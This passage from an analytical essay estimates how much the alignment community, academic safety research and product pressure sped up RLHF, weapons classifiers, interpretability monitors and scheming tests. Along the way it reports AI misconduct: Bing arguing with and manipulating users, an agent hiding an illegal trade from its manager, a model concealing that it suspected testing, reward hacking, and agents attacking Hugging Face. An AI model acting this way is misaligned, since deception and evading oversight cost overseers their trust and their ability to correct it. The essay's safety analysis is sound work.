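Selective memory has the opposite effect, since a community telling its own history mostly remembers what worked. Suppose it pursued 20 ideas, and four became safeguards that each came into use two years earlier than otherwise. The average gain is two years across those four ideas, but 0.4 years across all 20. Leaving out the failures doesn't change the delay for any of the four, but it makes the community look better at choosing problems than it was. A fair history of the alignment community would include, for example, the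 Machine Intelligence Research Institute's mathematics of ideal agents, which has no obvious place among the safeguards on Fable 5 or Astra.

A community's own history may also leave out rivals who failed, as the lists of multiple discoveries did, which makes the successful team look more alone than it was. But a rival's failure is evidence that the problem was hard, so including it doesn't necessarily raise the rediscovery rate.

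### Experts on historical turning points

People who know a lot of history can still resist alternatives to it. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) asked professional observers of world politics about moments when a small change might have redirected events. The experts tended to reject near-misses that threatened their preferred explanation of the past and to accept those that protected it. An alignment researcher might similarly accept that corporate indifference almost kept a safeguard out of use, but dismiss signs that a product team had almost built it first. Which rivals seem to have come close therefore depends partly on who is judging.

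In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (first published in 2001), Tetlock and Lebow (2017) found similar resistance among experts who were committed to general laws of history and liked settled explanations. But their experiments also showed that imagining alternatives in detail could change experts' minds. Experts who worked through specific ways the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have turned violent rated such endings more probable than experts who considered them as a single category.

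Exploring alternatives can correct for hindsight, but Tetlock and Lebow warn that experts who put a lot of effort into it may assign too much probability to too many of them. Listing more ways the crisis could have gone wrong did not make it more dangerous. The forum story about a world without the early AI safety advocates carries the same risk. A telecom company's agent that lies about engineers' visits is easy to picture, but each added detail makes the whole story less probable.

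An assessor can detect this by estimating the chances of both success and failure. Suppose an assessor lists the groups that might have built a safeguard within three years and puts the chance that at least one would have succeeded at 65%. A week later, the assessor lists reasons why they might all have failed and puts the chance of that at 55%. The two answers should add up to 100% but come to 120%, so the lists have inflated at least one of them. The chance of success is 65% if the first answer is right and 45% if the second is, so the assessor should report a range of 45% to 65%.

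### Loyalty and familiarity

People also tend to overestimate their own share of joint work. Medical Xpress (2016) describes a study that asked 699 business students what percentage of their study group's work they had done. In groups of eight or more, the claims added up to more than 140%. *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias* (Herz, Dan and colleagues, 2020) reports the same tendency among scientists.

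People also overestimate the contributions of large groups they belong to. *"National narcissism" is rife, finds survey of 35 countries* (Singal, 2018) reports that students' estimates of their own countries' shares of world history added up to 1,156%, an average of 33% per country. Newser describes a survey in which people in eight Allied countries claimed a total of about 300% of the Second World War effort. Most lowered their own country's share when they had to consider all eight countries.

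Loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because people also overestimated the importance of fictitious territories they had learned about, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. They seem to have given more credit to whatever they knew best. An alignment researcher may likewise underrate product teams simply because they have read hundreds of alignment papers and almost nothing about how companies build classifiers. Thinking about each of the other territories separately, instead of as one group, reduced the bias.

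Funders and companies also have stronger motives. Funders would like to hear that their grants mattered, and a company may prefer to believe that its own staff would have built every safeguard anyway, because that makes outside researchers look less necessary. But people with a stake may still be right. In psychotherapy research, therapies tend to do better in studies by researchers who favour them. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues' *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* examines the objection that researchers may simply favour the therapies that work. Some people likewise joined the alignment community because they had good reasons to think its work would matter, so an estimator shouldn't discard their judgement.

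Overclaiming is harder to detect in estimates of delay than in shares of work. Shares that add up to more than 100% must be overstated, but accurate delays can add up to more than the total time saved. If a safeguard needs a dataset from one community and a training method from another, and outsiders would take three years to replace either, then removing either community delays the safeguard by three years. The two delays add up to six years without any exaggeration.

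### A procedure for collecting estimates

Since warnings do so little, the estimator has to change what assessors see and the order in which they see it. Fischhoff takes a similar view in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), where he suggests that restructuring how people think about a past event may help more than warning them. For safeguards, the estimator could work as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off date just before the method's first clear success, and use only documents from before it. Someone who won't be estimating should collect them by topic and date, without favouring papers that now look prophetic.
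2. Write down which other groups existed at that date, what each was working on and what it planned to do next.
3. List comparable ideas from the same years that failed or that nobody adopted.
4. Give the file to assessors from different communities. Each writes down a yearly rediscovery rate, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's.
5. Publish all the estimates along with the assessors' affiliations.

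The list of failures provides a base rate. If three of ten comparable ideas came into use within five years, each idea had about a 7% chance of success per year, because 0.93⁵ is about 0.70. If two rival groups were working independently, each with that chance, the probability that at least one would rediscover the idea in a given year would be 1 − (0.93 × 0.93), or about 14%. An assessor who proposes 60% would need to explain why this safeguard was so much easier than the others.

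AI researchers who judge from old documents still know how things turned out. It would help to include a few assessors from neighbouring fields who don't know the history, and to record forecasts now for safeguards that companies haven't yet adopted. *Hindsight bias*, an essay from the alignment community's own forum, likewise advises writing down predictions in advance. Because product teams publish so little, public documents will also tend to make them look further behind than they were.

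One reason to publish every estimate is an experiment in social science. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, 2022) describes 73 teams that used identical data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects, and their choices of statistical method explained very little of the variation. Publishing only one team's estimate would have hidden this uncertainty.

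The estimator shouldn't adjust each community's figures by a fixed amount on the assumption that loyalty explains the disagreement among assessors. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that teams' results leaned towards their members' views on immigration. But *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, a reply, found that a coding error had excluded four teams whose data contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect was no longer statistically significant once the error was corrected. Publishing assessors' affiliations lets readers look for signs of loyalty themselves.

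### Three assessors, one safeguard

Suppose three assessors read the same file on a safeguard. An alignment researcher puts the yearly rediscovery rate at 20%, an academic at 50% and a product engineer at 80%. All three figures are illustrations. If success can come at any time of year, the median wait, by which someone else has an even chance of having succeeded, is:

median wait = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h)

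For the alignment researcher, that is −0.693 / −0.223, or about 3.1 years. The last two columns of the table show how much hindsight might matter. Each assessor's odds are halved there, on the assumption that hindsight doubled them, as it roughly did in Fischhoff's experiments. For example, a rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 8, or 11%.

| Assessor's yearly rate | Median wait | Still missing after 3 years | Rate with the odds halved | Median wait then |
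|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 years | 51% | 11% | 5.9 years |
| 50% | 1.0 year | 13% | 33% | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 0.4 years | 1% | 67% | 0.6 years |

The average rate is 50%, which gives a wait of one year. Three assessors who all said 50% would produce the same average, but readers would have much better reason to rely on it. Here, the alignment researcher thinks the safeguard had about an even chance of still being missing after three years, while the product engineer thinks someone else would almost certainly have built it. A funder who sees only the average can't tell that the assessors disagree about whether the community made a lasting difference.

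The spread also leaves out errors that all three assessors share, so the hindsight test is useful. The test probably overcorrects, because some of the increase in the odds may be justified and the dated file should already have removed part of the bias. It nearly doubles the longest wait but adds only about two months to the shortest, so hindsight matters most if the alignment researcher's estimate is closest to the truth.

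The estimator should next find out why the judges disagree. The product engineer may know of an unannounced prototype at a rival company, and a dated record of it should raise the other two estimates. The alignment researcher may know that the most promising rival group had already lost its funding, which should lower the engineer's estimate. If the judges still disagree as much after sharing all such evidence, the estimator should report a median wait of between five months and three years.

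## A full estimate for training on human feedback

RLHF is a good case for trying the whole procedure because its history is unusually well documented, and because one of its developers has argued publicly with a critic about what would have happened without it.

### How the method works

Developers use RLHF when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write a formula for it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes how people's judgements become a reward signal. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the judgements. They then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to adjust the original model until its outputs score well.

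In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested this on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is:

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Totals of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that a person prefers the option with the higher total. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the figure to 71%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

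The reward model saves labour because it can score behaviour that nobody has watched. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. After 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed almost as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour in total. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the method matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but the agent never got past the first level of Qbert.

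RLHF can only correct faults that the evaluators notice. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the object and the viewer, because evaluators looking at a flat image couldn't tell the difference. Casper and colleagues also point out that RLHF has not stopped people from tricking chatbots into breaking their rules.

### From academic precursors to ChatGPT

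Academics had worked on the basic idea for about a decade. In TAMER, a system that Knox and Stone developed from 2008, a person watched an agent and rated its behaviour as it acted. In work published from 2011 to 2014, Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. Wilson and colleagues used shorter segments in 2012, but never tested their method with real people. Daniel and colleagues worked on active reward learning, which saves effort by asking people about the cases where the reward model's predictions are least certain.

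Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's. They describe their main contribution as making the approach work with deep reinforcement learning, on much more complex behaviour than anyone had taught this way before. They also had people compare short clips instead of whole attempts, which cut the human time per comparison to about a tenth of what Akrour's method needed.

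Paul Christiano came to training on human feedback from alignment, and first posted about it in 2015 as a way to keep AI systems under human control. One of his early posts, *Efficient feedback* on Arbital, suggests training an evaluator to predict human ratings. It also considers using comparisons instead of scores, because scores would need constant adjustment as the system improved. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for a related project on human oversight. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the listing.

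*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's 2023 post, covers the next few years. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. In mid-2017, he and Alec Radford tried the method on a language model, but the results weren't promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving built a larger team for language models in 2018, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Christiano had hoped to finish one in the first half of 2018.

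A follow-up paper made the method look ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe came to lead the applied work, which produced InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models trained to follow instructions. OpenAI described the models in 2022; Christiano had left the company at the start of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were using RLHF on their leading chatbots. In 2026, developers still train on human comparisons, alongside written principles and feedback from AI systems.

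### Was it obvious?

Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, and that many alignment researchers agreed. He wrote this after RLHF had succeeded, but his earlier work supports his recollection. *Efficient feedback* calls the cost of human interaction a serious obstacle to experiments, and the 2017 paper says that using human feedback directly as the reward is prohibitively expensive.

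However, these doubts were about cost, and the 2017 paper settled them with experiments that used a few hours of contractors' time per task. A sceptical field would have been slow to start such a project, but anyone who started one would have had encouraging results fairly soon.

Christiano himself believes that somebody would definitely have done RLHF eventually. His example is John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, moved to language models after the success of GPT-3, and in Christiano's view would have used RLHF or something equally good. This is consistent with the earlier doubts, because few people had a use for the method in 2016, but by 2020 companies had powerful language models that were hard to direct.

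Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano posted, replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, so his interest is poor evidence of what people outside the alignment community would have done. Habryka added that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system in the 1.5 years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

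The gap was longer, since OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, almost two and a half years before ChatGPT. This strengthens Habryka's argument, because a longer period without rivals makes it more likely that outsiders had a low chance of starting such a project. If their chance was 60% each year, the chance that none would start is 25% over 1.5 years but only 10% over 2.5 years. If their yearly chance was 15%, the figures are 78% and 67%.

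But the other labs didn't need to rediscover the method, since OpenAI and DeepMind had published it in 2017. The other labs' failure to use it is better evidence that demand was weak than that the method was hard to invent. They may also have had projects they never announced. The main uncertainty in estimating the delay is therefore when companies would have started to want the method.

### The argument over how much it sped up AI

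Most of the 2023 exchange was about whether RLHF had sped up AI itself. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. He put himself among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not in the top 10.

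Habryka's estimate was far higher. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect, since he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano thought other differences mattered more. The public could talk to ChatGPT directly, through a free and convenient interface, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. He expected that a model trained on good written dialogues would have had a very similar effect. People would have noticed the progress anyway, probably no later than the release of GPT-4.

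Christiano found the $10 billion unreasonable until Habryka explained how broadly he was defining investment. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and guessed it could vary by about half from year to year. He attributed half of that variation to successful products, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the variation due to products. Another participant thought the totals were inflated and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies combined.

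Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2% to 5%. On that basis, they were closer than they had first appeared:

| What is missing | Who estimated it | Delay to powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017 to 2020 | Christiano | a few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | roughly 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought this money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does, and so would count for three to five times as much. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

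These figures are all guesses about AI progress, not about the delay of a safeguard. They still help in calculating relative delay, which is the safeguard's delay minus the delay of the models that need it. Even Habryka's 16 weeks is only about 0.3 years, so the correction for slower AI is fairly small if losing RLHF research would have delayed the safeguard by a year or more.

### What two comparisons show about substitutes

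Losing RLHF would hardly have mattered if a simpler method would have protected users equally well. The obvious candidate is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples. OpenAI released models trained each way in 2022, which allows a rough comparison.

*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of the two models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that people had rated 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, using a reward model based on human comparisons.

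Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, compared the RLHF model with the supervised one on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. The RLHF model did about as well on most tasks but worse at judging a text's sentiment and at deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Ye and colleagues conclude that RLHF makes answers more human-like without directly improving performance on such tasks.

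This supports Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well, but only for usefulness. The tests measured whether a model could understand a passage, but a safeguard has to work when someone is trying to get a harmful answer. One commenter in the 2023 exchange guessed that RLHF and imitation differ modestly in how often they produce good responses and more in how well they avoid bad ones. If so, average scores would miss most of RLHF's value as a safeguard.

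The comparison also doesn't show what would happen without human feedback, because OpenAI had used human ratings to select training examples for the supervised model. One participant counted this as a kind of reinforcement learning, since repeatedly imitating the best-rated outputs moves a model towards higher ratings. And OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as the training data.

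Microsoft's Bing chatbot seems to offer evidence on bad behaviour. *Sydney (Microsoft)*, an encyclopedia article titled with the chatbot's internal codename, reports that Microsoft had experimented with earlier versions in India since late 2020 and later tested one built on an early version of GPT-4. After the public launch in February 2023, the chatbot argued with users and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) describes how Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public. One measure under consideration was limiting conversation length.

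Habryka argued that Bing showed what happens without RLHF. He relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had rushed out a model with only supervised fine-tuning. Habryka thought the result was so much worse than ChatGPT that it wasn't a viable product, and he predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained the model badly. Bing often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though their developers had not used RLHF. Habryka agreed that poor data could plausibly be the cause but remained sceptical. Bing also read live search results, so users could influence it through what they posted online. That could have caused some of the strange behaviour under either kind of training.

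Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how Microsoft trained the chatbot. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised further training before the launch. HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying the company first did a lot of work to build a "safety harness". Another account says Microsoft used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, but doesn't make clear whether it did so before the launch. Microsoft later credited RLHF with "step-function improvements" in the quality of generative models' responses, but did not compare it with well-executed supervised training.

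Bing is therefore weak evidence about RLHF itself, but better evidence about commercial pressure. If the reports are right, Microsoft launched it despite having a reputation to protect and a warning from the model's developer. The company's interest in a well-behaved chatbot didn't ensure that the training was ready in time.

### Replaceable or harmful?

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that alignment researchers can't claim credit for RLHF. If others would have developed it anyway, the commenter reasoned, the alignment community's work on it made no difference. If they wouldn't have, the work was harmful, because it helped companies build more capable and profitable AI.

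Christiano answered the first half by arguing that when and how people do something matters, even if they would have done it eventually. The speedup calculation supports him, since even work that others would soon have duplicated can add more than a year of protection. Being replaceable likewise reduces a community's harms, as it does its benefits, without eliminating either.

He replied to the second half that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. Suppose RLHF research brought the safeguard forward by 52 weeks. If it also brought AI forward by one week, the safeguard arrived 51 weeks earlier relative to the models that needed it. With Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks, the net gain was 36 weeks. Considering this safeguard alone, the research was harmful only if it sped up AI by more than it sped up the safeguard, and every estimate in the exchange is well below that.

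But the calculation leaves out that faster AI means less time to develop every other safeguard. Someone who thinks those weeks are very valuable could accept all the numbers and still consider the research harmful. Christiano thinks the lost time matters less than it seems. He expects most effective safety work to happen once systems are close to being dangerous, and he argues that holding back RLHF would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later.

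He also gave what he considers the best argument against his own impact. One reason to do RLHF early was to start sooner on more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He had expected these to begin working on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but they turned out to need models about 100 times larger. Researchers could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. This reduces the value of the head start for later research, but not the protection RLHF gave users in the meantime.

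The dilemma therefore fails as a general argument because it requires each of two quantities to be either zero or decisive. Both can fall in between, depending on how long others would have taken.

### An illustrative estimate of the delay

The estimate needs a date for the routine use of RLHF, or something equally good, on a leading model. November 2022 is reasonable, because OpenAI released text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT that month. For the alignment community, the estimate assumes that the researchers lacked their motive but that the companies, the academic precursors and the pace of AI progress were unchanged.

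The estimate assumes that other people would have had little reason to start before GPT-3 became available in June 2020. From then on, companies had the same strong commercial reasons to want the method as they have to stop chatbots from abusing users, which suggests a 30% to 60% chance each year that someone would have started. The high estimate uses 15% a year instead, because companies were slow to adopt the published method. It raises this to 60% in March 2023, when GPT-4 would have made the need obvious.

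The other group would also have needed time to build a working system. OpenAI took more than four years from its first larger language project to ChatGPT, but it began with much weaker models and had to create its own tools. A later start would have been easier, so the estimate allows between one and two and a half years. Since the real gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was about 2.5 years:

delay = median wait for someone to start + time to build − 2.5 years

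All the rates and building times in the table are illustrations.

| Estimate | Yearly chance that someone starts | Median wait | Time to build | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 0.8 years | 1 year | none |
| Middle | 30% | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| High | 15%, then 60% from March 2023 | 3.0 years | 2.5 years | 3.0 years |

Without the alignment community, routine use of training on human feedback would have come between zero and three years later, with a middle estimate of about one year. Relative to AI capability, the middle estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.6 years after subtracting Habryka's 16 weeks for slower AI. The figures may also be slightly too high because they ignore the chance that someone else would have started before GPT-3. At 5% to 15% a year, that chance was 14% to 39% between 2017 and 2020.

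If we remove the academic precursors instead, Christiano and his colleagues still have a strong motive but less to build on. They might still have developed the method quite quickly. The formula for turning comparisons into scores comes from a 1952 statistical model, and *Efficient feedback* describes a learned evaluator as in some sense a very straightforward approach. But Christiano may have found it straightforward partly because others had already explored similar ideas.

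Suppose the 2017 result would have come six months, one year or two years later without the precursors. Some of that delay wouldn't have mattered, because language models were still too weak to benefit much. If this slack was one year, six months and zero respectively, routine use would have come no later, six months later or two years later. These figures are also illustrations. Academic machine-learning safety doesn't automatically get credit for the precursors, since Casper and colleagues trace much of the early work to human-computer interaction and ordinary reinforcement learning.

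The estimate for the alignment community depends most on whether supervised fine-tuning counts as an equally good safeguard. Several groups were already training models on written instructions when InstructGPT appeared. If their methods would have protected users equally well, the delay falls to about zero in all three rows. No other single change does that. In the high estimate, cutting the building time to one year still leaves a delay of 1.5 years, and using the 60% rate from the start still leaves 0.8 years.

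## Comparing the communities across several safeguards

One safeguard isn't enough to rank the communities, and RLHF is unusual because companies soon had commercial reasons to want it. Safeguards with less commercial appeal may have depended on alignment researchers for longer, and others may have depended more on academics or product teams. Classifiers, monitors of a model's internal activity, and tests for hidden misalignment cover much of this range.

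These estimates use a shorter method than the one for RLHF. We start from the date when a safeguard came into routine use on a leading model, then judge how likely the remaining groups were to put an equally good one into use in each later year. The delay is the median wait at that rate, so a rate of 80% a year gives a delay of 0.4 years, 35% gives 1.6 years and 10% gives 6.6 years. All the rates we use are illustrative. The low estimate is zero if the safeguard might not have depended on the missing group. As before, we assume that the missing group loses its motive while its people, the companies and the pace of AI progress stay the same.

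### Classifiers and the people who attack them

Companies used filters long before chatbots existed. In 1998, researchers at Microsoft and Stanford described an email filter that learned to recognise spam from examples. In 2017, Google's Jigsaw unit released Perspective, which scores online comments for abuse. Academics were studying attacks on filters by 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues at the University of Washington analysed what happens if spammers know how a filter works and rewrite their messages to get past it.

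The alignment community came to classifiers much later. In 2021, Redwood Research began training one to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and paid people to look for continuations that the classifier missed. Redwood built this filter to practise for later systems, in which a single rare failure might be catastrophic, rather than to meet customer demand.

Academic research on attacks became more relevant as neural networks improved. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. Several of them worked at Google, so universities don't deserve all the credit. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that a program could find strings of characters that made several companies' chatbots answer harmful requests. Anomaly detection probably contributed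 less, because a dangerous question about a virus can look much like a student's question.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, described in early 2025, drew on work on both filtering and attacks. Staff write rules for what to allow and block, a language model generates many examples from them, and developers train classifiers on those examples to screen requests and answers. People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind.

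OpenAI, the nearest rival, released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, a month before Opus 4, with a monitor that screened requests about biological and chemical threats. If only Anthropic had been missing, the delay would have been very small. But OpenAI's monitor is weaker evidence of what would have happened without the alignment community, because both companies had policies that tied stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and alignment researchers had helped to develop and promote such policies.

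The commercial incentive for weapons classifiers is mixed. A company would take some of the blame if its chatbot helped someone make a weapon, but most of the harm would fall on other people, and possibly no one would foresee it. The classifiers also annoy customers, as Anthropic found when Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries. Without the alignment community, a yearly rate of 20% to 60% seems plausible, with a middle estimate of 35%. That implies a delay of 0.8 to 3.1 years, with a middle estimate of 1.6.

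Academics would have been easier to replace. Users posted ways around ChatGPT's refusals within days of its release, and companies already employed security staff who test ordinary software by attacking it. A middle rate of 60% gives a delay of 0.8 years, and a pessimistic rate of 40% gives 1.4 years.

Losing the outside pressure on product teams might have caused a longer delay, because companies would have had little practice at running filters for millions of people. The middle rate of 40% gives a delay of 1.4 years, while 20% gives 3.1 years and 60% gives 0.8.

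Software can now do some of the attackers' work. Anthropic's bug bounty pays outsiders to report jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, and it has hundreds of participants. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of finding these jailbreaks at least as well as the participants do. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October. A shortage of human attackers would therefore probably delay a new classifier less today than in 2025.

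### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

The simplest monitor of this kind is a probe, which reads a model's activations. Developers collect activations from examples in which the model is deceiving someone and from examples in which it isn't, then fit a weight to each number. For a new piece of text, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results and a constant to get a score s. The estimated chance of deception is:

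p = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

A score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal published an early study of probes in 2016. They were trying to learn what information each layer of a network held, rather than to catch misbehaviour. By 2019, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, saw interpretability as a way to audit models for problems that their behaviour might not reveal. Anthropic later built a team around this research.

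The two communities are especially hard to separate here. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Apollo Research, METR, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as MIT, Harvard and King's College London. Some of the university researchers have the same motive as those at Apollo.

A probe can only detect what its developers chose to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both copies for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. It doesn't directly reward honest or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as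 training continued. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so.

Jack Lindsey reported in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, but now prioritises research likely to help safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less from reading its chain of thought. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*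 (2025).

Companies have some commercial reasons to want these monitors. A probe costs much less than having a second model read every conversation, and customers don't want agents that cheat. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, is the nearest commercial rival, but it works in a field that alignment researchers helped to build. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

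We can take 2026 as the start of routine use. Without the alignment community, companies could still have adapted academic probes to catch misuse. But they would have had less reason to look for thoughts that a model leaves out of its written reasoning, so a middle rate of 25% seems fair. That gives a delay of 2.4 years, with a range from 1.0 years at a rate of 50% to 6.6 years at 10%.

The academic contribution would have been easier to replace because a basic probe is logistic regression, a standard statistical method since the 1950s. If others had a 70% chance of replacing that contribution each year, its absence would have delayed these monitors by 0.6 years. At 40%, the delay would have been 1.4 years. Outside demand has had little influence on these monitors so far. Its absence would have delayed them by 0.4 years at an 80% annual chance of replacement and by 1.0 year at 50%. The low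 estimate of the delay is zero for both groups.

### Tests for hidden misalignment

The alignment community was worried about hidden misalignment long before anyone could test for it. In 2014, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that ordinary training might produce a model that behaves well only because it is in training. Apollo Research gave an early demonstration of deception in 2023, when a trading agent built on GPT-4 acted on an illegal tip and then hid this from its manager. Routine use of tests for scheming can reasonably be dated to September 2024, when OpenAI published Apollo's results alongside its o1-preview model.

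Academic security researchers had studied a related problem. In 2017, a group at New York University trained a network that read street signs correctly but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. The network passed ordinary tests because the testers didn't know the trigger. From 2019, an American intelligence research agency funded work on detecting such planted triggers. This research is the closest alternative to the alignment community's tests, but it deals with sabotage by a person, so a researcher would still have needed the idea that training could produce deception without a saboteur.

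A comparable precursor is hard to find among product teams. They test models for errors before release but had little reason to suspect a model of passing those tests on purpose.

Anthropic's 2025 experiment with a concealed objective shows how different this work is from ordinary testing. The model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models favoured, even when users wouldn't want it, and this produced 52 odd behaviours. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic told the four teams of investigators about one of these behaviours and asked them to explain its cause. A tester who corrected only that behaviour would have left the other 51 in place.

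Testing for hidden misalignment is now more routine. Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source tool for automated behavioural tests, in December 2025. A month later it added 70 scenarios to Petri, its automated auditing tool, and made the tests more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise them as tests.

Before the agent incidents of 2026, companies had little commercial reason to run these tests. The middle estimate therefore uses a rate of 5% a year until OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and 30% afterwards. The chance that nobody has produced the tests by July 2026, 1.83 years after o1-preview, is:

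0.95^1.83 = 91%

At 30% a year, this falls to 50% after another 1.7 years, for a total delay of 3.5 years. The total delay is 2.3 years if the rates are 15% and then 60%, and 5.5 years if they are 5% and then 15%.

The tests depended much less on the other groups. Academic work on planted triggers supplied useful techniques, and product teams ran the release process that the tests became part of. Removing either group delays the tests by 0.4 years at a rate of 80% and by 1.0 years at 50%, or not at all if alignment researchers would have managed without that group.

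### The delays side by side

The table adds the estimates for RLHF. The academic figure is the delay from removing all the academic precursors, many of which came from outside safety research. The product-team figure is new. Companies would have wanted RLHF even without demand for safeguards, because it makes models follow instructions, so removing that demand delays RLHF by 0.4 years at a rate of 80% and 0.8 years at 60%. All the delays are illustrative.

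| Safeguard | Delay without the alignment community | Delay without academic machine-learning safety | Delay without pressure on product teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 0.9 years (0 to 3.0) | 0.5 years (0 to 2.0) | 0.4 years (0 to 0.8) |
| Weapons classifiers | 1.6 years (0.8 to 3.1) | 0.8 years (0 to 1.4) | 1.4 years (0.8 to 3.1) |
| Monitors of internal activity | 2.4 years (1.0 to 6.6) | 0.6 years (0 to 1.4) | 0.4 years (0 to 1.0) |
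| Tests for hidden misalignment | 3.5 years (2.3 to 5.5) | 0.4 years (0 to 1.0) | 0.4 years (0 to 1.0) |

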